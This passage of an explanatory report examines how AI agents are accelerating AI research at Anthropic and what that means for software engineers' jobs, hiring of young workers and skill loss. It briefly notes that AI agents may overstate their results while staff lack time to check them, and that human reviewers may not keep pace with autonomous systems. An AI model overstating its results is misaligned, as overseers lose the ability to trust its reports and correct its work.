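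The gains could then compound, because a better Claude would speed up work on the next one. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic says it has not reached and does not consider inevitable. Lifland and colleagues now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best researchers and no AI. In August, even the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

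That is a large change of mind in response to one report. The new forecast extends an acceleration that is about a year old and that METR could not estimate more precisely than 1.3 to 3. A date in 2027 is worth taking seriously, but the evidence doesn't yet justify treating it as the likely outcome.

### The case that judgment or chips will set the pace

Claude has improved fastest at tasks where it can quickly find out whether it succeeded. Testing whether a program runs faster takes minutes. Learning whether a line of research was worth pursuing may take months and an expensive training run, so a developer can't easily give a model thousands of rounds of practice at choosing research directions. Anthropic concedes that good research judgment might not come from more data and compute, and might require another idea as important as the Transformer.

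Until AI has that judgment, people have to supply it, and they have little attention to spare. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, agents working interactively with staff worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. More agents won't help much if nobody has time to check which ones have overstated their results.

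Chips may be a harder limit, because Claude can't produce them by writing code. A shortage of chip factories or electricity could slow progress however capable the models become. Agents also use some of the compute that researchers need for experiments. According to Park, about 30,000 agents were active at once on a single platform at Anthropic in August.

Ideas also get harder to find. Cotra argues that when researchers make discoveries faster, they also use up the easy ones faster, so AI has to help them more and more just to maintain the new pace. By this reasoning, Anthropic's researchers may already need to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Staff informally report working about twelve times as fast. The two figures are close, but developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

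None of these limits has clearly taken effect yet. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't examine the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the details. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says the existing evidence is too weak to forecast how automated AI research will develop, and warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

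Full automation would remove the limit on human attention but not the one on chips. In Cotra's formula, adding labour always speeds up discovery, even with the same chips, and a hundred times as much labour would produce discoveries ten times as fast. This could fail for the team with the arithmetic idea. If it has chips for ten experiments a month, a million copies of Claude can choose those ten more carefully and find ways to make each one smaller, but at some point the experiments will be too small to predict how a large model behaves.

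## What happens to software engineers' jobs

Rao said on the podcast that Anthropic's need for programmers had grown. Business Today (2026) quoted him as saying of the productivity gains from AI, "We've hired a lot more people because of that." In the longer quotation in TechSpot, he added that new employees become more productive as they learn to use Claude, and that he thought this was starting to be true at many other companies.

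### Anthropic's headcount

On 30 September 2026 Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, 5.6 times as many as 21 months earlier, when it had roughly 940. These figures come from its stock-market filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

The words "because of that" are harder to check. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year earlier, and a company growing that fast would hire with or without AI coding tools. The headcount also covers the whole company, so it doesn't show how many of the new employees are engineers.

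Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in the year to September 2025 to more than $6.6 million in the following year. Nvidia's is slightly higher, at $7.2 million (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). At the earlier ratio, Anthropic would have needed about 25,000 people to bring in the later year's revenue. Claude may be part of the reason it needed so few, but revenue per employee also rises when customers use more of an existing product, which takes more chips but hardly any more staff.

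Anthropic's accounts show no sign that it is replacing its staff with computers. Its personnel expenses in the first half of 2026 were 5.9 times what they were a year earlier. Spending on compute and infrastructure grew more slowly, from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. But $1.9 billion of the increase in personnel expenses was stock-based pay. Anthropic linked this to its larger headcount, though its rising valuation may have contributed.

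### Amodei's argument

Amodei had made a more general argument in October 2025, in his conversation with Marc Benioff. He said that if Claude writes 90% of the code, "you need just as many software engineers", and perhaps more, because each can achieve more. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* reports that he also described teams as roughly ten times as productive. That is far above the 50% gain Anthropic's staff had estimated two months earlier.

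The argument doesn't depend on the factor of ten. Engineers who no longer type most of the code still have to decide what to build and whether the result is right, and they can do this for more projects than before. Simon Willison made a similar point to NPR that month, according to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). He thought AI could plausibly write a high share of the code, but expected the work to need as many people or more, because an engineer's job is to solve problems and typing code is only part of that.

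Amodei is less optimistic about the longer term. In May 2025 he predicted that AI could eliminate roughly half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (cited in Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2025). Both of his statements could be true if AI makes experienced engineers more valuable while companies stop hiring beginners, or if it helps engineers at first and replaces them later.

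### When cheaper software creates jobs

AI reduces the labour needed for each piece of software. It also makes software cheaper, so companies may want more of it. The number of engineers depends on which effect is larger:

```
engineers needed = features wanted / features per engineer
```

Suppose the online shop has ten engineers, who each build ten features a year. With Claude, each of them can build 20.

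| Demand after the change | Features wanted | Engineers needed |
|---|---|---|
| The shop wants no more than before | 100 | 5 |
| It wants twice as many | 200 | 10 |
| It wants three times as many | 300 | 15 |

A software company keeps all its engineers only if the number of features it wants grows as much as their productivity. Economists call the response of demand to price the elasticity of demand.

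Once companies have decided to use AI, expensive AI can be worse for engineers than cheap AI, because it leaves less room to cut prices and attract more work. Suppose each feature used to cost $20,000 in engineers' time and now costs $10,000, plus $4,000 for AI agents. The labour per feature has fallen by half but the total cost by only 30%, so a 30% price cut would have to double demand for the shop's work to save all ten jobs.

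*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) found this effect in a simulation in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When an AI cost 70% of a human wage, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points. When it cost as much as a person, unemployment rose by 9.2 points, because firms saved no money and so didn't expand. No firm dismissed anyone in the second case, and people lost out only because AI systems filled some of the vacancies. The simulated labour market is invented, so these figures are not a forecast, but the simulation illustrates how jobs can disappear without layoffs.

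Demand for software seems to be very elastic at Anthropic, where staff estimated that more than a quarter of the work they did with Claude would otherwise not have been done. An online shop might run out of useful features to build much sooner. Anthropic may also be growing partly at the expense of rivals, who then hire fewer engineers, so its headcount is weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

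### Specifying, directing and reviewing

Rao said everyone at Anthropic "kind of becomes a manager". Some engineers had described their work in similar terms in Anthropic's staff study of August 2025. One estimated that at least 70% of the job had become reviewing and revising code rather than writing new code. Another expected to be responsible for the work of up to 100 Claudes.

Someone has to tell an agent what to do, which can be hard. An engineer in the study knew many things about the team's codebase that Claude didn't, and sometimes found it quicker to do a task than to explain it. The shop's programmer may know, for example, that the accounts department copies delivery fees into a spreadsheet every Friday and that a change of format would break the spreadsheet. Engineers in the study mostly gave Claude work that was self-contained, easy to check, low-stakes or dull, and kept design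 decisions that required knowledge of the organization.

An engineer who directs several agents can try more than one solution. One researcher had many copies of Claude explore different approaches to a problem at the same time. Engineers also took on work outside their specialty. One who usually worked on parts of a program that users don't see built a complex user interface with Claude, which surprised the company's designers. Specialists are less necessary when colleagues can do an acceptable version of their work, so a company may need a different mix of engineers even if the total number stays the same.

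Reviewing code is a large part of the new job, but it may not remain so. In October 2025, Boris Cherny told NPR that an engineer should review every line of code. A year later, his team was merging some changes without human approval. According to Franzen, Anthropic also warns investors that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with autonomous systems. Engineers who retrain as full-time reviewers could lose that work to AI too.

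Engineers disagree about whether the new job is better. One who had programmed for 25 years called the change the end of an era and said that feeling competent at coding was a core part of their job satisfaction. Another had expected to feel scared or bored, but discovered that what they enjoyed was the finished product. On average, respondents said that they wouldn't have enjoyed 44% of their Claude-assisted work if they had done it without Claude.

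### Lost conversations and fading skills

One Anthropic employee was asking more questions than ever but taking 80 to 90% of them to Claude. Another relied on the team 80% less but considered the remaining 20% crucial. About half of those interviewed said they collaborated with colleagues as much as before. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, although they got better answers from Claude and learned faster.

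Some employees also felt they understood their work less well. An engineer who tracks down a bug by hand reads a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant, and learns how the system works along the way. When Claude goes straight to the bug, much of this learning doesn't happen. One employee used to explore every setting of a new tool and could discuss it from memory, but now had to ask an AI.

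Engineers need coding skills to supervise Claude, but they may lose those skills by letting Claude write the code. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision." Some engineers occasionally solve a problem by hand to stay in practice. Others don't mind if their skills decline, either because they think the skills would come back or because they don't expect to need them again.

Developers elsewhere have complained more bluntly. "It's making me dumber for sure," one told 404 Media, which found many similar complaints on programming forums. Neither 404 Media nor Anthropic tested anyone's skills, and Anthropic's survey was not anonymous, which may have discouraged complaints about Claude. The reports are still plausible, since most skills fade without practice. A company could check whether its engineers are losing skills by having them look for faults in unfamiliar code without AI, then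 repeating the test a year later.

### Layoffs at Snap and other companies

Snap, which says AI generates at least 65% of its new code, announced in 2026 that it would lay off about 1,000 people, or 16% of its full-time staff. 404 Media lists Snap among the companies that said they had cut jobs because of AI. The list also includes Meta, which planned to cut about 8,000 jobs, or 10% of its workforce, and Microsoft, which planned to offer voluntary retirement to 7% of its US employees.

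These are management's explanations. 404 Media doesn't say how many of the 1,000 people at Snap wrote software, or whether agents took over their work. A company may also cut jobs because sales disappoint, because it hired too many people earlier, or to pay for AI. In the last case, AI would be a cause of the layoffs even if it did none of the former employees' work. Executives have a reason to emphasize AI, because replacing people with better technology sounds more impressive to investors than correcting a mistake.

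The share of code written by AI is a poor predictor of which companies cut jobs. Anthropic reports the highest share and is hiring fast, while Microsoft has cut jobs even though its last published figure was 20 to 30%. Differences in revenue growth probably matter far more. To isolate the effect of AI coding, a researcher would have to compare engineering headcount at companies that adopted agents early with headcount at similar companies that adopted them late.

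Michigan Public mentions a San Francisco startup that fired two engineers for not using an AI coding tool enough.

### A 19% gap among young workers

Studies of the wider labour market don't rely on what executives say. The August revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of American workers up to June 2026. It compares occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones.

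Researchers found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The 19% is the gap in young people's employment between exposed and less exposed occupations, not the share of young people whom employers dismissed. Suppose each group of occupations employed 100 young people in 2022, and the less exposed group now employs 110. A 19% gap means the exposed group employs about 89, so 11 jobs have disappeared and 10 were never created. Employers can produce such a gap by hiring fewer graduates, without dismissing anyone.

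Software developers are one of the study's main examples. In slides from January, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used developer headcounts by age to illustrate the decline among young workers. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, reports that employment of older workers in two exposed occupations stayed fairly stable or grew.

### Is AI the cause?

The timing alone can't show whether AI caused the cutbacks. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, during a year when American interest rates rose sharply, and technology companies that had hired heavily would probably have cut back even without AI. Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the AI explanation flawed.

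The 2025 version of the Stanford study tested other explanations for the decline. It compared workers within the same firms, so that a general hiring freeze at one employer wouldn't count as an effect of AI, and still found a 16% relative decline. The decline also remained when the study excluded technology firms and when it excluded jobs that people can do from home. It was concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks instead of helping people with them, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

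*年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese article about the revised study, reports that the study is now more cautious. Measured the same way, the gap grew from about 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and part of it predates the wide use of generative AI. The results that adjust for each firm's hiring also now depend more on the choice of statistical model. The researchers describe the gap as a pattern in the data and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

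Remote work is another possible cause. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites research in which accounting for remote work considerably weakens the apparent effect of AI in some settings. This conflicts with the Stanford team's 2025 test, and the disagreement is unresolved.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for a rise in unemployment in a US government household survey. They compared recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 with graduates in earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. They found no significant rise in any comparison, even when they also counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

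This doesn't contradict the Stanford result. If a computer science graduate can't find a programming job and becomes a shop manager, employment in an exposed occupation is lower, but the graduate isn't unemployed. AI may be making it harder for graduates to start a career as a software engineer, even if it isn't leaving many of them out of work.

Evidence from other countries is also mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. A large fall in hiring can have little effect on headcount. If a firm of 100 people loses ten a year and hires eight replacements instead of ten, its hiring falls 20% but its headcount falls only 2%. A Statistics Canada study reported in November found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring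 of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause.

Demand for some kinds of programming can grow while demand for other work falls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of freelancers in which demand for writing and translation dropped sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%.

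### Where experienced engineers come from

In 2025, Anthropic's engineers often preferred to give Claude small, self-contained tasks that were easy to check, the kind that suit a beginner. The shop might once have asked a new graduate to fix the delivery rule. She would have learned how the shop calculates prices, and a colleague would have explained why the invoice has to use the same rule. If an agent fixes the rule instead, the shop saves her time but loses a cheap way to train her.

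Experience still matters when the agent is wrong. A security engineer at Anthropic called one of Claude's solutions "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior engineer might propose. Only someone with enough judgment would have noticed the danger. A senior colleague who learned to program by hand said a beginner would now need to make a deliberate effort to develop that judgment instead of blindly accepting what the model writes.

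Beginners may adapt better than senior engineers expect. Staff at Anthropic said that Claude makes junior engineers more productive and bolder in choosing projects, and that it can coach them. But beginners first have to get hired. A company has little reason to train more of them than it needs today, because it pays for the training, while any shortage of experienced engineers would appear years later and affect its competitors as well.
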